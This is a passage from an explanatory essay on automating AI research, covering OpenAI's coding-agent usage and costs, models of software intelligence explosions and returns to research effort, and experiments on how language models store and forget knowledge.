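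Its report also gives some idea of which work still needs people. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs, and one team had stopped holding help sessions for researchers. But high-level planning was still a very small part of the output. In more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had stepped in at least once. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks, as in the ten-day project above.

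Another part of the report shows that the computing power an agent uses would otherwise go to other work, so its price includes the value of that work. In August, new security rules restricted work on Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI tracked, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the fall by moving work to other models.

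OpenAI's figures published in November show that median daily use reached $2,400 in October and use at the 90th percentile reached $23,000, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the running time as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. The fourfold rise in median use since mid-August fits the trend Emberson found in the earlier data in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

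That growth is in spending, not necessarily in efficiency. In the cost model, A rises when the same money buys more work, but here researchers' usage, valued at list prices, quadrupled. OpenAI says usage can rise because people are more active, because they have moved to more expensive models, or because the models and the software around them behave differently. If most of the increase came from more expensive models, the price of a useful machine-day might not have fallen at all.

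Success rates are more informative about price, because a company pays for failed attempts too. OpenAI estimates that agents finished 23 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in March, and 46 per cent in October. If every attempt costs the same and failures are easy to spot, the average number of attempts needed to finish a task fell from 4.3 to 2.2, which would halve the price. But OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Success rates also depend on the kind of work. EconoTimes reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at watching training runs for problems, and 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

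Estimating machine labour in equivalent human days is hard even when all the work is public. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked language models how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 per cent of the days on which someone contributed contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something else.

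### Agent spending and pay

Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000 a year and $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. At the 90th percentile, $23,000 a day comes to $5.75 million. These sums are large enough to compare with salaries, but a fair comparison needs the full cost of employing a researcher, including shares. In its account of what it cost to run GPT-5 and the models offered with it, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on staff compensation and about $4 billion on computing power for serving users between August and December 2025. The staff figure is a business cost for the company, so we can't turn it into a daily wage for a researcher.

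We can estimate how much a researcher would have to cost for the agents to be worth their list price. OpenAI gave 101 people a hypothetical choice, and the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. By that answer, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without, so agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If each of the six uses the median $2,400 of agents a day, the agents cost $14,400 a day and replace four researchers. The two cost the same if a researcher costs $3,600 a day, or $900,000 a year. If researchers cost less than that, hiring them is cheaper than using agents at list prices.

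This is only a rough estimate. A team with one or two heavy users would spend far more than $14,400 a day, which would raise the wage at which agents pay for themselves. OpenAI's real costs may be well below its list prices, which would lower that wage. Respondents also didn't have to make the trade, and may value agents for reasons other than output, such as being spared tedious work.

### Crossover

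Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point after which a system improves mainly through its own work rather than that of outsiders. In the first version of the cost model, crossover happens at A = 4, when the company replaces all its engineers with machines. If machines take over the work gradually, crossover could come long after they become cheaper than people at most tasks.

Katja Grace's example of a system far short of crossover is a search engine whose own staff use it. If it saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, or one hour in a 2,000-hour working year, it contributes to its own improvement, but people still do almost all the work. If the time saved doubled every year, it would reach 1.6 per cent after five years and pass 50 per cent after ten. A search engine probably couldn't get that far, because it can't save more time than its staff spend looking things up. A system that can do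 more kinds of work has a higher limit.

Grace wanted to know where Bostrom expected crossover to be, and OpenAI's figures show that the answer depends heavily on what we count. OpenAI's agents overtook its research staff in running time around June 2026. But if six people with agents do the work of ten people without them, the agents account for only 40 per cent of the team's output. Their share of OpenAI's progress would be even smaller if we also counted outside contributions, such as better chips.

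Credit for ideas is harder to divide. The Rundown AI reports that researchers interviewed by OpenAI said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If a result needs both a person's idea and an agent's experiment, losing either would lose the whole result, so we could give each full credit and the shares would add up to 200 per cent.

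## Statistics on research effort and software progress

If AI agents eventually do all of a company's research, progress will speed up as long as their ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. If the difficulty grows faster, progress will slow down. No company has fully automated its research, so there is no direct record of which happens. But there are decades of data on how much research people put into a technology and how fast it improved.

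### More labour against harder ideas

In Charles Jones's equation, dA/dt = k L^λ A^(1−β), A is software efficiency, L is research labour, λ allows for duplicated effort, and β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.75, doubling research labour multiplies the rate of progress by 1.68 instead of 2. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency cuts the percentage growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by 29 per cent.

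When machines do the research, L is their computing power, C, times A, so the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. With C fixed, growth is faster than exponential only if λ is larger than β.

We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past growth. If A has grown at a steady rate g while research labour grew at a steady rate n, then λn = βg, so λ/β = g/n. This ratio is the returns to research effort, the number of times a technology doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If effort doubles every four years and the technology doubles every two, the returns are 2.

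The letter r has two meanings in this literature. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses it for the returns to research effort. Growth is faster than exponential when either is above 1, but their values can differ. If λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.25 and Forethought's is 1.5. If λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, Forethought's r is still 1.5 but Ord's is only 1.1.

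The difference affects how soon growth becomes extreme. If A initially grows at 100 per cent a year, it reaches infinity after four years in the first case and ten years in the second. From steady past growth, we can learn only the ratio of λ to β. So even with perfect records, we could tell whether growth would accelerate, but not how sharply.

### Falling research productivity in chips

The eighteenfold rise in chip research that Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. In chips, the growth rate stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014 while the number of researchers rose, so productivity halved about every ten years. They found that research productivity also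 fell in farming and medicine.

The same figures are compatible with an intelligence explosion, because they imply high returns to research effort. Effort on chips doubled just over four times in that period, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the technology. If the supply of researchers had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, progress would have accelerated despite the falling productivity. Forethought gives similar returns of about 5 for graphics chips from 2006 to 2022, and about 7 for computing hardware over a longer period, though it says both may be overestimates. For the economy as a whole, returns are below 1, because research effort has grown faster than output per person.

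It is also unclear how much we can infer about research in general from single products. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* argues that Bloom and his co-authors did not settle the matter. When a product becomes too hard to improve, entrepreneurs may replace it with a new one that has more room for improvement. Research on each product could then get harder even if research as a whole did not. Something similar may have happened in AI when many researchers moved from image recognition to language models.

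### Estimates for software

Forethought illustrates the two outcomes with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, its efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two AIs need three months, and progress slows down. If it requires only three, they need a month and a half. If each doubling keeps requiring 50% more papers than the last, the doublings get shorter and the whole infinite series takes eight months.

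The figures for real software come from Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in each field. The last column below shows how the length of each doubling would change if machines did all the research on fixed hardware, with no duplicated effort.

| Field | Returns to research effort | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 119% |
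| Linear programming | 1.1 | 94% |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 82% |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 | 77% |
| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic problem) | 3.5 | 61% |

Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI. But the 90 per cent range for its returns is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with progress slowing down. For language models, Forethought cites only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested returns at least as high as those for image recognition.

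Forethought also makes a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The median type of algorithm improved by 28 per cent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. That gives returns of about 4. But most programmers don't work on improving these algorithms, and Forethought treats the result with particular caution.

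Forethought then adjusts the estimates for factors missing from the data. Gains from fine-tuning a trained model, or giving it better tools, multiply the gains from better training, which could double the returns. Software research also gives AI new abilities, which could double the returns again. Forethought's best guess after these adjustments is between 1 and 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because the historical gains came while computing power was growing and its scenario holds hardware constant. The range now includes both outcomes, and the adjustments are mostly judgements.

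Progress could be fast even with returns below 1. Forethought puts the recent doubling time for software efficiency at about six months and guesses that full automation might shorten it to one or two months. If the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. With returns of 3, the next three doublings would take 19, 12 and less than 8 days.

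Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) survey the methods behind such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* and warn that the work is "riddled with difficulties". Effort is especially hard to measure. Counting a field's papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, and counting a company's employees misses the academic research it relies on. Image recognition efficiency doubled about every nine months, so returns of 1.4 imply that effort doubled about every 13 months. If effort instead doubled every eight months, returns would be 0.9.

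These statistics also cover only human researchers. Machines that can copy what earlier machines learned might avoid much of the burden of knowledge, which would give them a lower β and higher returns, but we can't estimate how much lower from data on humans.

Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the data and assumptions behind this debate are weaker than most people realize. They think experiments are now the best way to improve the evidence.

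### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and their supply of it grew throughout the period covered by the software estimates. Some of the progress those estimates credit to people may therefore have come from larger computers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress came directly from using more computing power. On that assumption, holding hardware constant would immediately halve progress, even if software research were unaffected.

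How much a shortage of computing power would slow software research depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution. In one example from Forethought, the elasticity is 0.83, and unlimited AI labour makes software progress at most about 30 times as fast. This limit is extremely sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and computing power have equal weight in the formula, the maximum speed-up is 2-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 512-fold at 0.9 and more than 500,000-fold at 0.95. Computing power could therefore be a true bottleneck and still leave room for enormous progress. Epoch AI, in a passage that Forethought quotes, says it knows of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

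In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. Their model combines Jones's equation with a formula for replacing computing power with labour, and its conditions for explosive growth depend on this elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth with fixed computing power |
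|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ is larger than β |
| Exactly 1 | λ multiplied by labour's share of research input is larger than β |
| Below 1 | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

If β were negative, even a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So in their model, a software-only explosion is plausible only if the elasticity is at least 1.

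The estimated elasticity of substitution between computing power and staff is 2.58, based on 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that suggests the two can replace each other.

The second version of their model counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of total computing power. The largest models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. Their model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, more labour would bring no progress without more of these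 large experiments.

The two versions differ on which experiments matter. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments even on fixed hardware. This is true for experiments that train a model to a fixed level of ability. But better algorithms also improve the largest model the company can train. If the models used in experiments have to improve at the same rate, the company can't run any more experiments than before.

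Small experiments might make large ones unnecessary. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to extrapolate like this raises the number of useful experiments but doesn't change the condition for explosive growth. Only an ability that kept improving could remove the bottleneck, and the model doesn't include such improvement.

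The second estimate has a serious problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much computing power most of the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training, a ratio taken from a 2024 press report about OpenAI. This assumption implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the quantities the second model is supposed to study. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of their equation, which could by itself push the estimated elasticity towards zero.

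Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks on the first estimate as qualitatively similar, but one check, which calculates the price of computing power differently, gives an elasticity of 0.89. This is below the threshold of 1, though the difference is within the margin of error. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would allow labour alone to speed up research by a factor of about 300. Their figures also don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites.

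Neither Jones's equation nor Whitfill and Wu's has a term for losing knowledge. Whitfill and Wu note that algorithms that worked well for GPT-2 might work badly for GPT-4, which a depreciation term could represent. Without such a term, neither equation can separate slow discovery from poor retention, the same problem Benkard described for steady aircraft production.

### A calculation for language models

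The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a rough estimate for language models. He estimated that algorithmic progress reduced the computing power needed to reach the same performance by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. Computing power grew fourfold a year, while the research workforce roughly doubled after adjusting for quality. He counted that doubling as a factor of 1.6 to account for duplicated effort.

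Greenblatt also needed to know how much of the progress came from labour. He guessed, partly from asking people, that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. Since 10^0.4 is about 2.5, this gives computing power an exponent of 0.4 and leaves 0.6 for labour. From these numbers he concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was about as likely as not.

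A reader pointed out that the calculation gave different answers depending on whether progress was measured over a year or some other period, and Greenblatt accepted the reader's correction. In the corrected version, the combined research input grows by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3, each year. If efficiency grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, then doubling both inputs produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency. When computing power is fixed, only labour can grow, so the returns are 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9.

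Davidson replied that better algorithms would produce more capable AI researchers as well as more copies of them. Each doubling of training efficiency might then have the same effect as about two doublings of research labour. The table shows the corrected method's results for three guesses about computing power, with and without this adjustment.

| Slowdown with a tenth of the computing power | Returns if one doubling of efficiency doubles labour once | Returns if it doubles labour twice |
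|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.17 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 times | 0.90 | 1.8 |
| 3 times | 0.72 | 1.4 |

In the middle column, a small change in the guess about computing power determines whether progress accelerates. In the last column, progress accelerates in every case. The value of a more capable researcher may therefore matter more than the compute bottleneck, but there is less evidence about that value. Davidson based his figure on small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

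Davidson started his own estimate from the returns of 1.4 for image recognition. He doubled this to 2.8 to account for greater capability, then raised it to 4 for improvements made after training. He then lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have larger machines to explore, and to 1.2 because returns would fall as software approached its limits. His final range was 0.4 to 3.6. The central figure stayed close to the starting value only because large increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. Greenblatt later raised his probability of a software-only explosion to about 60 per cent.

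They also disagreed about how much effort is duplicated. Davidson's central guess for λ was 0.4. Greenblatt pointed out that, taken literally, this would make 1,000 average researchers no more productive than one average researcher working 16 times as fast, which he found hard to believe. He guessed about 0.55, although he thought 0.4 was plausible for small changes in the size of a large team. A low λ would give an AI company a strong reason to run faster copies rather than more copies, if it could choose between them.

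*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects to treating more capable researchers as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. On that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's work on the first GPT models. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform, from efficiency, how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power. Past gains in efficiency may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks.

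### Improvements that depend on scale

Some algorithms are more useful on larger computers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

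Much of the measured gain from the transformer therefore came from using it at a larger scale. If computing power had stopped growing before the transformer was invented, researchers would have seen a smaller improvement and might not have recognized its importance. By contrast, the choice between Adam and stochastic gradient descent, two common training procedures, made about the same difference at every scale in the same study.

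Finding the improvements may depend on scale too. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithmic changes that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. With fixed hardware, AI researchers might still find many smaller improvements but miss some of the most valuable ones.

The choice of target also changes the estimate for image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. OpenAI measured the computing power needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found a slower doubling time of 16 months from 2012 to 2019. Research on fixed hardware would be more like OpenAI's test, because researchers could not look for easy gains at new scales. If effort grew at the same rate in both cases, OpenAI's doubling time would lower the returns from 1.4 to 0.8. The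 comparison is approximate because the studies cover different periods, but it suggests that hardware growth could account for the whole margin above 1.

### When computing power grows too

These calculations hold computing power fixed to isolate the software loop, but AI companies would probably keep buying chips, and AI could also help design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors at once. Progress in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of research elsewhere causes the equations to reach infinity within six years.

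A simplified calculation shows how a little automation of chip research can make progress accelerate. Suppose software research has returns of 0.8, too low to accelerate progress on its own. Chip research has returns of about 5, and machines provide 5 per cent of its input. When machine labour doubles, software improves by 0.8 of a doubling and chips improve by 5 × 0.05, or 0.25 of a doubling. Better software and better chips both supply more machine labour, so the gains add up to 1.05 doublings, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

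The calculation assumes that better chips are available immediately, but manufacturers need months to adapt their factories. It also assumes that chip research will keep yielding the high returns it has in the past. A total of 1.05 is far too close to 1 to support a confident forecast. Ord points out that growth models are extremely sensitive near such thresholds and that measurements of AI are rough and noisy.

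Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. But we can learn little from past data about what happens when the supply of research labour changes that quickly. Human research teams have grown over years, as companies recruited and trained people, whereas an AI company could add a million machine researchers as fast as it can start the software. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research "off the balanced growth path", when inputs no longer grow at steady rates, as an open problem.

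## Experiments on what neural networks retain

A million AI systems doing research would speed up progress only if later systems could use what they found. A language model can keep a finding in its weights, in its context window, or in external files.

Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts. A model can use the knowledge stored in its weights at any time without looking anything up, but adding knowledge takes more training, which can damage what is already stored. A model's context is the text it is currently processing, including the conversation and any supplied documents. The model can use a new fact in its context immediately, but the context has a limited length and disappears when the session ends. Files can hold far more and last indefinitely, but the model has to find the right one and read it into its context each time.

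A model can use knowledge stored outside its weights very well when it is given the right file. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened after their model's training data ended. Without the articles, the model could answer none of the questions about these disasters. When given the correct article for each question, it got every detail right 91 per cent of the time. But the researchers chose the article, and a research agent with a million notes would have to find the right one itself.

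Finding one item in a long text can also be hard. *Nested Learning* (2025), a paper on new designs for memory, tested whether a small transformer could retrieve a long identifier from irrelevant text. The transformer succeeded 78 per cent of the time with 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of text and 41 per cent with 16,000. Commercial models handle much longer texts.

Agents in everyday use keep long-term memories mainly in files. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code reads a file of project notes at the start of each session, and ChatGPT saves details about its users for later conversations. Neither method changes the model's weights. Notes work well for storing facts, such as the command that runs a project's tests, but poorly for practised skills.

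### How much the weights can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts fit into a model's weights. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Because they generated the facts at random, they knew how much information there was to learn. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking one of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits, and a whole biography takes about 50. They trained models of many sizes on these biographies and calculated the fewest bits each model must have stored to reproduce the facts as accurately as it did.

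The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (a parameter is one weight) when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Putting a marker at the start of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of two.

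Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) got a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?* by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, or 704 bits of information. Training makes the strings more predictable to the model, so they can be encoded in fewer bits with its help, and the total number of bits saved is the amount it has memorized. As the researchers added more strings, this total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can memorize about 5,100 strings. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so models use little of the extra precision to memorize.

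The figure depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The table shows what each rate would mean for a trillion-parameter model.

| What the model memorized | Bits per parameter | Capacity at a trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.8 | 100 gigabytes |
| Biographies, each fact met 100 times | 1 | 125 gigabytes |
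| Biographies, each fact met 1,000 times | 2 | 250 gigabytes |
| Random strings | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes |

These are long extrapolations, since the models that memorized random strings had at most 20 million parameters, but they suggest that a large model can store a lot of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could hold more than 140 times that. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a less optimistic estimate, that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, if it went through the data 100 times.

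Capacity rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so it is not a fixed cap on growth, since a company can build a larger model. The number of repetitions needed looks like a more serious limit. A researcher can often remember a colleague's result after hearing it once or twice, whereas the models needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to fill their capacity.

Models also train on far more text than they could memorize. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that text. When they trained models on real text, the models memorized particular passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that also worked on new text. One explanation is that sharing information between examples saves space.

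The number of bits a machine stores is a poor measure of its skill. A table of the sums of every pair of three-digit numbers contains about 11 million bits, while the rule for adding digit by digit takes only a few lines. A machine that replaced the table with the rule would store fewer bits and could also add longer numbers.

### Why new learning overwrites old

Training a network on new material can destroy its old abilities, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers have studied it since at least 1989. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that networks forgot rapidly and drastically, although some early researchers had thought the effect might be fairly mild.

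Neural networks forget because the same weights serve many purposes, and ordinary training changes them to reduce errors only on the examples it is using. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might answer an old question with a + b. The correct answer is 10, and the network has learned a = 5 and b = 5. It answers a new question with a + 2b, which should also be 10 but is 15. Standard training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the new error fastest and stops at a = 4 and b = 3. This corrects the new answer but lowers the old one to 7.

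The network could have answered both questions correctly with a = 10 and b = 0, but training missed that solution because the old question was no longer in the data. Mixing old examples in with the new ones, which researchers call replay, would have found it. If a third question is added, for which the network's answer is a + 3b and the correct answer is 14, no values of a and b get all three right. The network will then get at least one wrong however it is trained.

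Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found both situations in real models. They taught a model with 2 million parameters to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and do a second kind of addition. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model was too small to memorize the whole addition table, so it must have learned at least part of a method. With standard training, it lost each skill as it learned the next, but with replay it kept all four. Instead of storing old examples, the researchers saved a copy of the model before each new task and had the copy generate examples of the earlier tasks, so a system may be able to rehearse what it knows even if its original training data is gone.

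They then taught Spanish to two small models that had learned English. The first had trained on 20 tokens per parameter and had plenty of spare capacity, so it improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter and was nearly full, so whenever it improved at Spanish, it got worse at English. This matters in practice because companies train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run.

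In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of several models during training and found that forgetting was concentrated in the output weights for tokens that rarely appeared in the new text. A small change to the training procedure reduced forgetting by 39 to 68 per cent in all seven settings where training was stable, without harming the new learning. Repairing the same weights afterwards recovered less than 5 per cent of the loss, so they have to be protected during training.

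### Attempts to learn without forgetting

If shared weights cause the damage, one remedy is to change fewer of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced part of one layer in a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a million memory slots. Each token uses only a few slots. For each new fact, they updated only the 500 slots that the fact used heavily and ordinary text seldom used. They taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and then tested it on older general knowledge. Its score fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when they trained all the weights of an ordinary model and 71 per cent when they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The model with memory slots learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two.

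Part of the advantage came from a simpler training procedure, which helped the memory slots but not the other two methods. When all three used the same procedure, the slots still led to the least forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), a follow-up, reports that models learned quickly and forgot little when such slots were added after their main training. If that holds for large models, a company could give an existing model a better memory without retraining it from scratch.

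Lin and colleagues object to replay because a model has to rehearse more and more as it learns. If learning each new finding took computation proportional to what the model already knew, then with fixed computing power, knowledge would grow only as the square root of time. But in most of Marek and colleagues' experiments, each training step used one batch of new examples and one of old, which roughly doubles the computation per step no matter how much the model knows. They tried sequences of up to four tasks, so we can't tell whether equal shares of old and new examples would be enough after thousands of tasks.

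How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate supplied answers, whereas in reinforcement learning it learns from its own attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. As reinforcement learning improved a model's score on the new task, its scores on older tests hardly changed. Supervised training could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp drop in the older scores.

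The best predictor of how much a model forgot was how far its answers on the new task had shifted from those it would have given before, measured by the change in their probabilities. In one experiment, a network had to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. If the network already answers 4 for a 4, reinforcement learning can leave that answer alone. Supervised training might teach it to answer 2 instead, which changes the weights without making the answer more correct.

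The researchers then worked out which correct labels would require the smallest shift and used them for supervised training. The network forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the answers a model learns from, and a developer can get the same advantage with supervised training by choosing correct answers that require a small shift.

Self-distillation, the method that Shenfeld and Damani's team tested on the disaster articles, does this by using the model as its own teacher. One copy is given an expert's example or the relevant article, and a second copy attempts the task without it. Training then moves the second copy towards answers to which the first copy gives a high probability. The table compares self-distillation with two other ways of putting the articles into the weights.

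| Training method | Questions answered with every detail right | Questions that depend on the facts indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |

In a separate test, a model learned three skills in turn by self-distillation and kept the earlier ones, but with supervised training it lost each skill as it moved to the next. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as long as supervised training. It did worse than supervised training in a model with 3 billion parameters, which learned too poorly from examples to be a useful teacher for itself. The advantage of self-distillation grew with model size. Shenfeld and colleagues also say that some forgetting remains.

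A harder test gave much worse results. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models 20 invented facts one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After teaching the last fact, they asked the models about the first 19. Some questions, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid, required the models to apply a fact.

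| How the model learned each fact | Questions about earlier facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The same statement repeated | 1% |
| Self-distillation from the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Self-distillation from the model's own answers | 27–31% |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

Here self-distillation did worse than supervised training on varied examples, the reverse of the result with the disaster articles. The invented facts mostly contradicted what the model already knew, which may explain some of the difference. Even with the best method, the model's score on 100 general questions fell from 81.0 to 62.3 per cent after 20 facts, or nearly one point per fact. If a research assistant lost general ability at that rate with each discovery, it would soon be useless.

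How long the model retained a fact depended on how it learned later facts, while how the original fact was taught made no clear difference. After learning ten later facts by repetition, the model could answer about 8 per cent of questions on the original fact, compared with about 46 per cent when the later facts came with varied examples. Repetition also changed the weights more, so O'Neill and colleagues caution that smaller weight changes may explain some of the benefit of varied examples.

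A model may still retain a fact that it can't produce. Among facts that the model had learned by repetition but could no longer answer any questions about, the original statements kept 69 per cent of the probability they had gained in training. In 69 per cent of the wrong answers, the model gave a more recently learned fact. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes earlier studies in which a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, brought back abilities that seemed lost. Restoring access to a fact should take far fewer resources than learning it again, although O'Neill's team did not show that their own forgotten facts could be recovered.

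*Nested Learning* describes a design called Hope, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. The fast parts adapt to the current text and the slow ones preserve what came earlier. In one test, models had to learn two little-known languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their context. An ordinary model could learn either language separately, but lost most of the benefit when it learned one after the other. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory did almost as well learning them in sequence as the ordinary model did learning each one separately.

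A drawback of the main version of Hope is that it compresses the text into a memory of limited size, whereas a transformer keeps the full text available. When the task was to find particular items in 16,000 tokens of text, Hope succeeded 15 per cent of the time and a transformer 61 per cent. A second version, which kept the transformer's way of looking back at the text, did about as well as the transformer.

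All these experiments are short compared with the series of improvements in an intelligence explosion. A method that lost 1 per cent of a model's old abilities with each new skill would look almost perfect after three skills, but after 100 the model would have kept only 37 per cent of its original abilities.

### What passes to a successor

A company can train a new model on the old data and everything its systems have found since, instead of continuing to update one model. The new model learns old and new material in the same run, so it avoids much of the forgetting that comes from learning things in sequence. The company can also reuse its code, including the training software and tools that earlier systems wrote. Copying data and code loses nothing, but the new model still needs a training run to turn the data into knowledge it can use.

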